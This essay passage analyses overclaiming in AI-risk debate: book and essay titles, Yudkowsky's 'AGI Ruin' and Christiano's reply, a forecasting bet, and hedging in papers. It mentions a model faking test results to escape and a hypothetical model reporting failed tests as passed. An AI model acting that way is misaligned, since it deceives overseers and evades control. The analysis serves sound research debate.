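The best-known slogan about AI risk is probably the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim in the book that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like "the present understanding of AI". The title omits the conditions about techniques and understanding.

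| Missing from the title | What the authors write elsewhere |
|---|---|
| What "it" is | An artificial superintelligence, not AI in general |
| The methods | Anything remotely like current techniques |
| The state of knowledge | Anything remotely like the present understanding of AI |
| The steps | AIs will develop goals of their own, those goals will conflict with ours, and a superintelligence would win the conflict |
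| The probability | "Very high" |
| The way out | Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, and people can still prevent it |

The fuller claim also doesn't specify when somebody will build a superintelligence or how long people would survive afterwards. The subtitles of Yudkowsky and Soares's book do explain what "it" is. The American subtitle, which Huntington (2026) gives in a review for a family medicine journal, is "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". The British one is "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", which also lets readers know to expect one side of an argument.

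Directly after the fuller claim, the authors add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." They are less absolute in an online answer to readers, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which says the book's title isn't meant to convey "complete certitude". They compare themselves to someone who sees a friend lifting a vial of poison and shouts, "Don't drink that! You'll die!" A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would mention that in the warning.

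People do talk like this, and nobody would accuse the shouter of overclaiming because one victim in a hundred survives. If Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident, leaving out their remaining doubt changes little. The comparison works less well for the steps of the argument. Doctors know from past cases what a poison does, but many of the people Yudkowsky and Soares want to warn doubt that the vial contains poison at all, and only the book's arguments could persuade them.

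Yudkowsky and Soares chose to be blunt. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people have "a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". Yudkowsky accepted that their book might put some readers off, but thought somebody had to describe what was happening and see how the world responded. The interview's headline shows how easily a claim changes when somebody else shortens it. "Too fast" suggests that building the same thing more slowly would be safe, but they object to anyone building it at all with methods like today's.

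### What reviewers made of the certainty

Several reviewers in established outlets accepted the tone of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to an encyclopedia article on the book, Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times, called it compelling and disturbing, and Anjana Ahuja found it "chillingly plausible". Huntington thought the tone "not shrill".

The reviewer for Lawfare, which covers law and national security, objected that the central thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "remains unproven". The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The reviewer didn't think the book had settled any of these questions. An EA Forum user's *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was harsher. The user had hoped for a detailed account of how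 modern AI systems work and why current safety efforts would fail, but found the book vague, with "a completely abstract argument".

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the American military's Joint AI Center, endorses Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the book's website, but doubts its title. He is sceptical that AI development is heading for human extinction. He allows that his scepticism may be a failure of imagination, and thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration either way.

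The blogger Bentham's Bulldog objected to the certainty in most detail. His 2.6% comes from five ways in which humanity might escape, each with a probability that assumes the others have failed. Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, reproduces them:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them (70%).
- Researchers invent better methods that work (70%).
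- An AI does something alarming before it is fully capable, and people shut it down (60%).
- A superintelligence turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Part of the gap between 2.6% and the book's near-certainty exists because the two sides answer different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, so the first escape, in which nobody builds one, isn't a counterexample. Neither is the fourth, in which people stop in time, as Yudkowsky and Soares want them to. Without those two, the chance of disaster on Bentham's Bulldog's own figures is 30% × 30% × 80%, or about 7%. The third escape relies on methods that nobody has invented yet. If those methods are too new to be "remotely like current techniques", that escape drops out as well, and the figure rises to 24%.

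These figures are rough, partly because Bentham's Bulldog counts disempowerment as well as death. If he also gave up his hope that ordinary training will be enough, his estimate would be 80%. So he and the authors mainly disagree about whether current training methods produce safe systems, and readers can't learn that by comparing "everyone dies" with "2.6%". The word "remotely" in the fuller claim is also vague. If somebody built a superintelligence with improved methods and nobody died, the authors and their critics could disagree about whether the claim had been wrong.

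Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks critics who call the book overconfident have misread it. He says its thesis is that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. He thinks it's a mistake for a non-expert to become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short introductory book. Their pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions without finding any.

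Harms is right that a claim about the world differs from a claim about how sure to be of it. But people who state something flatly also convey that they are sure. A forecaster who announces "It will rain tomorrow" can't object when listeners take her to be sure, although she never mentioned her confidence. Harms's defence also concedes more than he may have intended. If the book doesn't give a newcomer good reason to be as sure as its authors, its title is too strong for the evidence it presents, even if the title fairly reflects all the evidence they have. They are in a similar position to Omar, though they show far more of their reasoning than he did.

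Harms is more persuasive about the "if", the most useful word in the title, which is lost on readers who remember only "everyone dies". He complains that critics hear a prophecy, when Yudkowsky and Soares "predict conditional doom, but also conditional hope". He also separates the title's claim, which they consider "an easy call", from whether humanity will build superintelligence soon, which they don't. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likewise applies "easy call" to the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

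### Five words

Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong developer who posts as Raemon and had proposed a dedicated epistemic-status field, argued in *You Get About Five Words* (2019) that compression like this is unavoidable when a message has to reach many people. He estimated that someone could say about 4.3 million words to one person by talking for three hours every working day for a year. Ten people might all read a couple of books, or perhaps 200,000 words. A hundred people will all have read only several blog posts, and a thousand only one. For anyone trying to coordinate thousands, the limit is "about five words".

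Arnold warned in the epistemic status that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced". A commenter on an earlier EA Forum version, *You have four words*, pointed out that millions of people have read Harry Potter, and asked whether an audience of 100,000 would get only one word. Arnold's later explanation addresses the question about audience size. Working memory holds roughly four to seven chunks, so an idea that people pass on while barely paying attention shrinks to between two and seven words, but no further. The explanation doesn't address the Harry Potter example, but people read novels for pleasure, and few alignment treatises can rely on that.

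There is a good case for a blunt book title, because far more people will see it than read the book. Arnold adds that if authors don't shorten their own message, others will, and may distort it. Semafor's headline is a small example.

This defence of slogans is much weaker among specialists, though Arnold did see the problem among insiders. He put the size of the effective altruism movement at around a thousand people, and said that even there nuanced articles had been reduced to "EA is Talent Constrained", which members then misunderstood. But another commenter guessed that at least a thousand effective altruists had read a book's worth of the same material. Both could be right, because people who have read the same book may remember only a phrase from it.

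Arnold's limit therefore applies to what readers remember and repeat, and an author writing for colleagues still has room to state the conditions on a claim. A researcher who answers a colleague's detailed objection with "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" can't use that limit as an excuse, because the colleague is already paying attention and has probably read the longer argument.

Authors also have some choice about what the five words preserve. The EA Forum commenters suggested several short messages, including "AI will kill us", which has no condition. A reader on LessWrong who often uses Arnold's idea offered "Default AI destroys all value". It is no less alarming, but "default" implies that a different course could lead to a different result, as does "if" in the book's title.

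Arnold's own title is a useful test of the theory. He changed it from "You have four words" to "You have about five words", and anyone who repeats the new title also repeats the hedge "about". The warning that the numbers were made up is in the epistemic status, which people leave out when they quote the title.

### Names that contain a conclusion

People can also misunderstand each other when a technical term stands in for a broader idea, even if they are trying hard not to. Harms spoke to Bentham's Bulldog before replying to him and had him confirm a paraphrase of the five escapes. Harms still took "RLHF" literally, as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of an AI's answers steer its training. He doubted that developers would use it much for superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog had in fact meant ordinary alignment methods in general, as another user, 1a3orn,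 suggested.

A question was enough to fix that mistake, but a name does more harm when it contains a conclusion that nobody has argued for. The alignment researcher Alex Turner took this point from an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who mocked programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and so assuming what they set out to show. McDermott advised calling such a part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

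Turner (2024), in *Dreams of AI alignment*, applies this to a long list of terms, including "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and "reward". The last shows most clearly how a word can replace a step in an argument:

1. Developers train an AI system by giving it a reward.
2. A reward is something that whoever receives it wants.
3. So a very capable system will want its reward, and may seize control of whatever supplies it.

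The second step is true of dogs and employees. In reinforcement learning, though, a "reward" is a number that the training algorithm uses to determine which behaviour to strengthen. A system might come to want that number, but that claim needs an argument, and the everyday meaning of "reward" makes the argument look unnecessary. If developers had called the number "reinforcement", which Turner considers better but not perfectly neutral, more readers would ask why the system should want it. Turner estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such confusions.

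Turner also made the much larger claim that the argument for expecting AI accidents rests largely on "subtle word games". Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, agreed that many of the terms mislead people but denied that the better arguments depend on them. They used an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra as a test case. Turner thought her guesses about an AI's long-term goals would be harder to justify without the word "reward". Greenblatt replied that she could write "thing that resulted in reinforcement" throughout and the argument would still hold, though he granted that "reward" might make it seem stronger than it is.

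Substituting a duller word is a good test because anyone can apply it to a particular argument. Turner's essay is mostly a list of terms, which can show that they are misleading but not how much of the case for risk depends on them. He told Greenblatt that he hadn't meant the essay to support the claim about word games and had only been mentioning another of his beliefs. Judged by the evidence in the essay, the sentence making that claim was an overclaim. A later version on his own site, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, omits it and adds "reasoning" models and "hallucination" to the list. Those two words have little to do with doom, but they can make readers assume that a system thinks or perceives as people do.

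Other commenters doubted that changing the vocabulary would help much. One preferred to police arguments rather than words, and didn't want to add a disclaimer to every use of "expectation" to prove he knew what it meant. Another thought Turner's long substitutes created a false sense of understanding. Turner suggests replacing "optimal" with a phrase about expected utility relative to somebody's "imputed beliefs", but researchers don't know how to reliably tell what an AI believes, or whether "belief" is the right concept.

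The most practical suggestion was to ask for an example. If someone argues that "unbounded optimization" leads to a takeover, the listener can ask for a typical case. The speaker might describe an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and so turns every available resource into shoes. The listener can then ask why anyone should expect a real system to want anything in that way. A definition would be harder to question, and the speaker might well get it wrong.

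### Slogans from people who expect less danger

"AI is easy to control" is the title of a 2023 essay by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose. The title doesn't specify which AI, who controls it or with what. According to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, the essay estimates the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which Pope and Belrose call "a tail risk worth considering". With about eight billion people alive, that means about 80 million deaths in expectation. An easy task can still go wrong one time in a hundred, but few people would guess from the title that Pope and Belrose consider the risk that large.

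Pope and Belrose do give a probability. In reply to Byrnes, Belrose added an important condition: the arguments hold in a wide range of scenarios as long as developers align AI by "white-box optimization", which means adjusting the inside of the system directly instead of only rewarding it or giving it instructions. Soares criticized the word "easy" in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. When a current system gives a bad answer, people can mark it down, retrain it and try again, but he expects them to be dead after the mistake that matters. In the Alignment Forum discussion of Byrnes's post, a commenter saw reasonable hope of aligning AIs step by step as they become smarter, but didn't think anyone could put the risk of this failing below 1% without a concrete plan for doing it. Lawfare made the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, that a confident phrase stands in for a step nobody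 has established.

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who objected to extinction probabilities. They explain that the contentious title is a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how we should treat AI. A reader could accept the description and reject the prediction, but the phrase makes it easy to accept or reject all three together.

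"AI as Normal Technology" supplies most of the qualifications missing from its title in the first few pages. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They say they can't be certain and aim to describe the median outcome. They give no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether they consider a much faster transformation unlikely or almost impossible.

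Many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant anyway. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They had kept "normal" to signal their opposition to people who treat AI as a unique, potentially superintelligent force. Yudkowsky similarly accepted that a blunt book would put some people off.

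In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their core thesis as "a very weak claim", roughly that AI affects society only as people deploy it, which gives people many chances to shape the effects. Yet they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, and think that keeping control of AI without aligning it doesn't "even seem particularly hard". Those are strong claims, and evidence for the weak one does little to support them. To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale".

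Critics have attacked the word "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology*. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an EA Forum user points to an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI, and asks how that could be normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay's appeal is not evidence against it, just as the appeal of frightening stories is not evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares.

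In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects to calling AI normal. She reports Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that AI was a "normal technology". They had deliberately left out the "a" because their views apply to the whole range of technologies that people call AI, not to one particular kind. Few readers could be expected to notice that distinction.

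By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had begun to lead with a different adjective, calling advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three writers expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, which the original 2025 essay barely discussed. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and the 2025 essay had already described electricity as both transformative and normal, so the two positions are compatible. But the new piece appeared in a newsletter still called *AI as Normal Technology*, and someone who knows only that name would probably expect them to deny that AI is transformative.

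## A close reading of "AGI Ruin" and the replies to it

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), subtitled "A List of Lethalities", gives 43 numbered reasons for Yudkowsky's pessimism. He posted it on LessWrong in June 2022, three years before his book with Soares. In the preamble, he explains that he had failed several times to write a well-organised version. He says readers arrive with different ideas about why people would survive AGI, and each wants their own idea answered first. He settled for "a poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was to publish nothing.

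In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky assumes that readers know and accept two basic ideas. Orthogonality is the idea that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would want many of the same things, such as resources and not being switched off. He tells anyone who doesn't see why these are true to find a different introduction.

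The preamble also limits what the list claims. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would also accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for perfect safety. He concludes that, on the present course, humanity won't get even "a significant chance of there being any survivors".

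"AGI Ruin" gives no P(doom). In an earlier dialogue, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked Yudkowsky for the probability that an unexpected development, which Yudkowsky called a "miracle", would save humanity. Yudkowsky said that if he had a number he probably wouldn't publish it, but when pressed he put it below 10%.

### Four points in detail

The 43 points vary a great deal in how much support they come with, as four of them show. The third of these mentions corrigibility, which means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

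| Point | Claim | Support given | Support assumed | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | No task is both safe for a weak AI and powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one | Nobody has named such a task, and stopping every rival takes a lot of power | Safety requires one decisive act, and rivals are only a year or two behind | "There are no pivotal weak acts" |
| 15 | AI will probably improve in a fast burst that breaks many safeguards at once | Human evolution | Training an AI is enough like natural selection | "seem likely", "may" |
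| 23 | Reasoning about how to reach a goal works against corrigibility | You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and MIRI looked for a formula and failed | Instrumental convergence, and MIRI's research | "is anti-natural" |
| 33 | An AI's thoughts are nothing like ours | Nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking | None named | "utterly alien on a staggering scale", then "very likely" |

Yudkowsky states point 7 more flatly than the other three. He has a real argument for it: if people can't stop their rivals now, they need an AI that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves, and such an AI is too capable to be safe through weakness alone. But this argument holds only if safety depends on a single decisive act, as he asserts in point 6. Several modest uses of AI might together make people much safer, and an AI could help by being fast and cheap to run without being cleverer than its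 users.

The first sentence of point 15 is properly hedged with "seem likely". The evidence is that humans acquired contraception and other technology in a rapid burst and stopped serving the "goal" of reproduction that evolution had selected them for. Yudkowsky calls this "our one data point". He then predicts that people will "rationalize reasons" why the comparison doesn't apply to AI training, which makes the point sound much more certain than "seem likely" without adding evidence.

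The failure described in point 23 is evidence that no formula exists, but its strength depends on how likely MIRI was to find a formula if there was one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that no formula exists, and an 80% chance that MIRI would have missed one that did. The failure should then raise the reader's credence that none exists from 50% to only 56%.

Point 33 has the weakest support. If nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, nobody is in a good position to say that its thoughts are alien. Yudkowsky may have had other reasons, but he doesn't give them there.

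Forty-three reasons also sound like more evidence than they are, because many share a basis. Points 15, 16, 21 and 22 all rely on the comparison with human evolution, so a reader who rejects that comparison has to give all four less weight.

Readers can easily forget the caveats that apply to the whole list. In point 24, Yudkowsky calls the two main approaches to alignment "unsolvable", but according to the preamble he means unsolvable in time and on the first critical try. Near the end, he says that some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken, but "not necessarily in a hopeful direction". The warning is fair, but readers can't tell which of the 43 points it should weaken.

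### Christiano's reply

Two weeks later, Paul Christiano responded with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that it could plausibly exist soon, that many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties, and that no current plan was especially likely to work without many changes. He mostly worded these agreements with phrases like "good chance" and "could plausibly", so the two men often shared the same worries but disagreed about how sure to be.

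Christiano used "clearly overconfident" for three of Yudkowsky's positions and "wildly overconfident" for two:

- **Alignment has to survive a drastic shift from low to high intelligence ("clearly").** Christiano replied that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.
- **Capabilities will jump sharply ("clearly").** He thought the arguments for this didn't make sense and that Yudkowsky applied the comparison with evolution poorly.
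- **People couldn't check a decisive plan proposed by an AI ("clearly").** In nearly every field of research, he said, checking a result is much easier than producing it.
- **Powerful AIs will reason about consequences in ways that lead them to dangerous behaviour ("wildly").** He thought many of the points about how AI generalises were roughly right, but the reasoning was too sloppy to support several steps of inference.
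- **AIs will be very alien ("wildly").** He thought they might learn much of how to think by predicting humans, and might transform the world through speed and low cost before they understood it better than people do.

In all three "clearly" cases, Christiano also called the position "probably wrong". He was right to separate these judgments, because an overconfident claim can still be true. His "probably" also seems to have matched his own estimate. Four months earlier, he had put the chance of a "hard takeoff", roughly the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects, at 30%.

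Christiano's charge about sharp jumps is hard to check against the list, where Yudkowsky wrote only that fast gains "seem likely". Christiano was also relying on earlier conversations with Yudkowsky, and he may have described Yudkowsky's real confidence correctly. But someone who had read only point 15 and the reply would have seen a hedged sentence treated as a firm conviction.

Christiano sometimes missed what Yudkowsky had written. He complained that Yudkowsky often blurs two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything from experiments beforehand. But Yudkowsky writes in point 3 that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. His doubt, which he sets out in later points, is whether lessons from weak systems will still apply to strong ones.

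Christiano's reply was more effective against the sweeping claims at the end of the list. Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity still has only one gamepiece" able to produce such a document, meaning himself. Christiano pointed to a report from his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, on getting AIs to reveal what they know. By Christiano's count, it describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and about half of the ten are also on that list. Christiano has an obvious interest in rating the report highly, but one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that only Yudkowsky could write such a document.

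### "Mostly stated without argument"

Christiano put the words "Mostly stated without argument" above his disagreements, so readers know that they are getting an informed researcher's opinions and that when an argument is missing, they haven't overlooked it. This label is more useful than Yudkowsky's warning, "poorly organized", which covers the order of his points but not how well he supports them.

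But the label doesn't weaken any of the claims beneath it, so it can't justify the word "clearly". Christiano's main criticism was that Yudkowsky makes "confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". That criticism would still have applied if Yudkowsky had put the same label above his 43 points. The same standard applies to Christiano when he says, without giving examples, that checking is "much, much easier" than producing in "virtually every domain".

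He does have a lighter burden of proof in one respect, because a critic can show that a claim hasn't been established by finding a missing step, without proving the opposite. In his remark about MIRI, for example, he argued only that MIRI's failure was weak evidence against corrigibility being achievable, since MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. But "wildly overconfident" is a claim about the size of Yudkowsky's error, and a reader needs more than a missing step to accept it.

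The label also understates how much Christiano argues, since he gives reasons for many of his disagreements. For example, he thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape what they train. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, he would expect those humans to have both traits within the range of present human behaviour. Readers who took the label literally might skip this argument, which bears on four of Yudkowsky's points.

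### The list four years later

In April 2026, a LessWrong user called lc, who isn't an alignment researcher, reviewed the list against recent AI systems. lc still agreed with most of the points, giving many of them only a tick, but came away with a distinctly negative impression of Yudkowsky's perspective and thought Christiano's predictions had held up better.

lc thought point 8 had held up badly. Yudkowsky argued that the best methods for solving problems we want solved readily generalise to problems we don't want solved, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. lc replied that companies spend billions of dollars training AI on particular kinds of task, and that it improves much faster at those than at everything else. On point 15, lc observed that no sudden burst of progress had arrived, although developers were already using AI heavily in AI research. lc also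 disagreed with Yudkowsky that people can fully understand an AI's plan only if the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. AI systems were far better than lc at finding security flaws, lc said, but lc could have followed any of their steps if the systems had explained them.

lc sided with Yudkowsky on point 13, which says that many problems won't appear on their own until AI is dangerous. Christiano had objected that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. lc thought he hadn't read the whole point, because Yudkowsky says there that people could deliberately produce such problems early.

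lc's charge that Yudkowsky makes "weakly true" statements that seem to support much stronger ones is more important for judging overclaiming. lc's example is point 12, which says that operating at a high level of intelligence is a "drastic shift" from operating at a lower one. That is true of the gap between GPT-3 and a superintelligence, but developers don't have to cross it in one step. They only have to keep each model under control long enough to prepare for the next, slightly stronger one. lc thinks the argument depends mostly on phrases such as "far out-of-distribution" and "sufficiently powerful", because Yudkowsky never specifies how far or how powerful.

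The charge is fair for the argument from sudden change. Point 12 is alarming mainly if capabilities jump, so it isn't the independent reason it sounds like. Since Yudkowsky says only that fast gains "seem likely", the two points together can't support near-certainty, though he may have other arguments for it.

Commenters made a good case that lc had misread several points. One said that statements like point 12 are only meant to lay out the basics so that readers share a starting point. Another described how danger might arrive suddenly even if capabilities grow smoothly. A series of models might each seem harmless, until one only slightly stronger than the last can fake its test results and escape. In that case, handling every previous model safely would be poor evidence about the next one.

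lc was least careful with point 4, where Yudkowsky says that we can't just decide not to build AGI. lc thought this was probably wrong, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares now call for exactly that in their book. A commenter quoted the rest of the point, which says that restraint by the major powers would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. So Yudkowsky had already made the exception, but he put it several sentences after a flat opening.

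In another case, a commenter persuaded lc to withdraw a criticism of point 19, where Yudkowsky had argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than about its own inputs. lc had responded by imagining a sceptic who watches an AI build a structure around the sun and still asks whether it cares only about its sensory data. lc denied misunderstanding the argument, but agreed that the section attacked a straw man and promised to remove it.

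The argument about point 8 ended unresolved. Habryka pointed out that software engineering is one of the skills that make AI dangerous, and that models trained to be good engineers also become good lawyers. Another commenter, who leaned towards lc's view, said it was hard to judge without numbers on how far training on one task improves performance on others. AI companies presumably have those numbers, but lc and Habryka didn't.

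lc also complained that Yudkowsky was regularly the only person in these debates who made no testable predictions. A commenter found at least one. In September 2022, Yudkowsky set up a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to scientists in 2006. He bet its probability down to 25%. The commenter admitted that the result would be tricky to interpret, because a "no" could mean either that researchers can't read the models or that the patterns inside them are simple.

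### The Olympiad forecasts

When lc praised Christiano's record, a commenter asked whether Christiano hadn't lost his bet with Yudkowsky about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both men had given probabilities for the same event, which was rare. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), published four months before the two lists, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano treated this as exactly 16% because Yudkowsky didn't give a higher figure.

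In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental models had each solved the same five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits, with no tools or internet, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). The market that tracked the forecasts, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolved yes on 9 December 2025, after Christiano confirmed the result.

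Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by two to one:

16% ÷ 8% = 2

A reader who began with no preference between the two forecasters should now think it 67% likely that Yudkowsky's approach to such questions is better. A reader who began at four to one in Christiano's favour should still prefer him by two to one. Five independent results like this would take the first reader only to 97%. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92% to 84%, or about 1.1 to one, and moved the first reader from 50% to 52% in his favour.

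This one result also doesn't show that either forecast was unreasonable. A commenter on Christiano's post had said 30%, almost twice Yudkowsky's figure and almost four times Christiano's, and when asked for the reasoning, called it "just an intuition". If the medal proved that Yudkowsky had a deeper understanding than Christiano, the same argument would imply that this commenter understood more than either of them.

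Even two to one may be too generous. Another commenter argued for closer to 1.05 to one, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had also warned that a gold medal could depend on how easy that year's problems were for machines. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) similarly argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano's separate forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, fared better in 2025. His rule normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, and OpenAI's model couldn't solve it.

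The Olympiad is almost no evidence for or against the 43 points, because a machine can win a medal whether or not it is corrigible, and because Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. They had looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk being badly wrong, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky named some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect before 2045 unless the world was ending.

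Christiano's declared updates are more informative than the score. He said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, at which point he would no longer have considered it "probably wrong". Most of Yudkowsky's readers never said what would change their minds, so the medal can't be used to judge whether they had been too confident.

### Whether a list was the right form

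A LessWrong reviewer of Christiano's reply defended "just stating your beliefs" as a useful kind of post, even without much justification. The reviewer was still showing the reply to people who had gathered from social media that everyone worried about AI safety believed the same things. A list is good for correcting that mistake because it can report what somebody believes accurately without arguing for each belief.

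The same defence covers part of *AGI Ruin*. Readers who already know the arguments don't need them all repeated, and the numbering lets them go straight to the point they reject, as Christiano and lc often did. Yudkowsky also said who he was writing for. He can fairly leave out the case for instrumental convergence if those readers know where to find it.

Many readers didn't have that background, though. According to lc, a lot of people outside the San Francisco Bay Area first saw all the arguments for doom in one place when they read this list. They had little chance of telling a summary of a well-known argument from a personal hunch, since Yudkowsky presented both as "true things". Even readers with the right background couldn't have supplied all the missing support, because the arguments mostly hadn't been written down in public where people could examine them, according to Christiano,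 who knew the background as well as almost anyone.

Yudkowsky had partly explained why in the dialogue with Ngo, where he said that much of his knowledge comes from skill in using deep generalisations and that trying to convey its real source "feels doomed". People do have skills that they can't put into words. Christiano answered with the example of two mathematicians whose experience gives them opposite intuitions about a theorem. They can't settle the matter by comparing intuitions, so they have to look for a proof. Christiano added that if Yudkowsky's intuitions come from evidence about the world, they should help him make better predictions than people who don't share them.

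So a list was a reasonable way for Yudkowsky to tell colleagues what he believed, but a poor way to persuade anyone else that survival was as unlikely as he thought. He could have made it much more useful by briefly noting for each point whether he had argued for it there, had argued for it elsewhere, or was relying on his own judgment. He came closest in point 23, where he mentioned that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula, which allowed Christiano to explain why he gave that failure so little weight.

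## Hedging and overstatement in research papers

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's assertions in *AGI Ruin* were much stronger than the arguments behind them. Scientists try to avoid this in their papers by hedging. Linguists have studied hedging since the 1970s, and Ken Hyland's 1998 account of how scientists hedge is one of the best known.

### What hedges are for

Hyland defined hedging as the expression of "tentativeness and possibility", which writers use to avoid committing fully to a statement. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012) repeats some of the examples he collected from journals, including one that begins "It seems that".

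Hedges mark uncertainty, but according to Hyland they also show deference and protect the author. Someone who writes "our results appear to differ from Lee's" may be quite sure that they differ, but want to leave Lee room to reply. An author who only "suggested" an explanation is also less embarrassed if it turns out to be wrong. In *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, Chen, Song and Heo (2017) treat citing a source as a hedge too, because it shifts responsibility for the claim to somebody else. "As Lee showed, these models seek power" sounds confident, but it makes Lee responsible if the claim is wrong.

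Readers often can't tell why a writer hedged. James Watson and Francis Crick opened their 1953 paper on the double helix with "We wish to suggest a structure". The word "suggest" doesn't show how confident they were, and scholars have argued over whether they meant to be modest.

In 1989, Greg Myers claimed that hedging is so common in research articles that an unhedged sentence that looks like a claim is "probably not a statement of new knowledge". Choi and colleagues point out that Myers hedged this claim too, with "probably". If Myers was right, a hedge partly marks a claim as the paper's own contribution, and outsiders who read it purely as doubt will underestimate how sure the authors are.

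### One result in six wordings

Suppose researchers give a language model 200 coding tasks, and on 30 of them it reports that a failed test passed. They could describe this result in many ways.

| Sentence | What the authors did | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model reported failed tests as passed in 30 of 200 tasks. | Gave the count | Exactly what they observed |
| The model may report failed tests as passed. | Hedged the observation | Too weak, since they saw it happen 30 times |
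| The model sometimes reported failed tests as passed, perhaps because training rewarded this. | Hedged only the explanation | Good, if they haven't tested the explanation |
| The model clearly reports failed tests as passed. | Added a booster and dropped the frequency | Readers may think it usually does this |
| Language models systematically report failed tests as passed. | Widened the claim to all models | An overclaim from one model and 15% of tasks |
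| Language models may systematically report failed tests as passed. | Hedged the wide claim | Defensible, but it would also have been defensible before the experiment |

The second and last sentences both contain "may", and it does little good in either. In the second, the authors use it to express doubt about something they saw. In the last, they use it to generalize from one model to all models without telling readers how big a leap that is. A hedge is most useful when attached to the part of the sentence the authors doubt, as in the third.

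### Counting hedges

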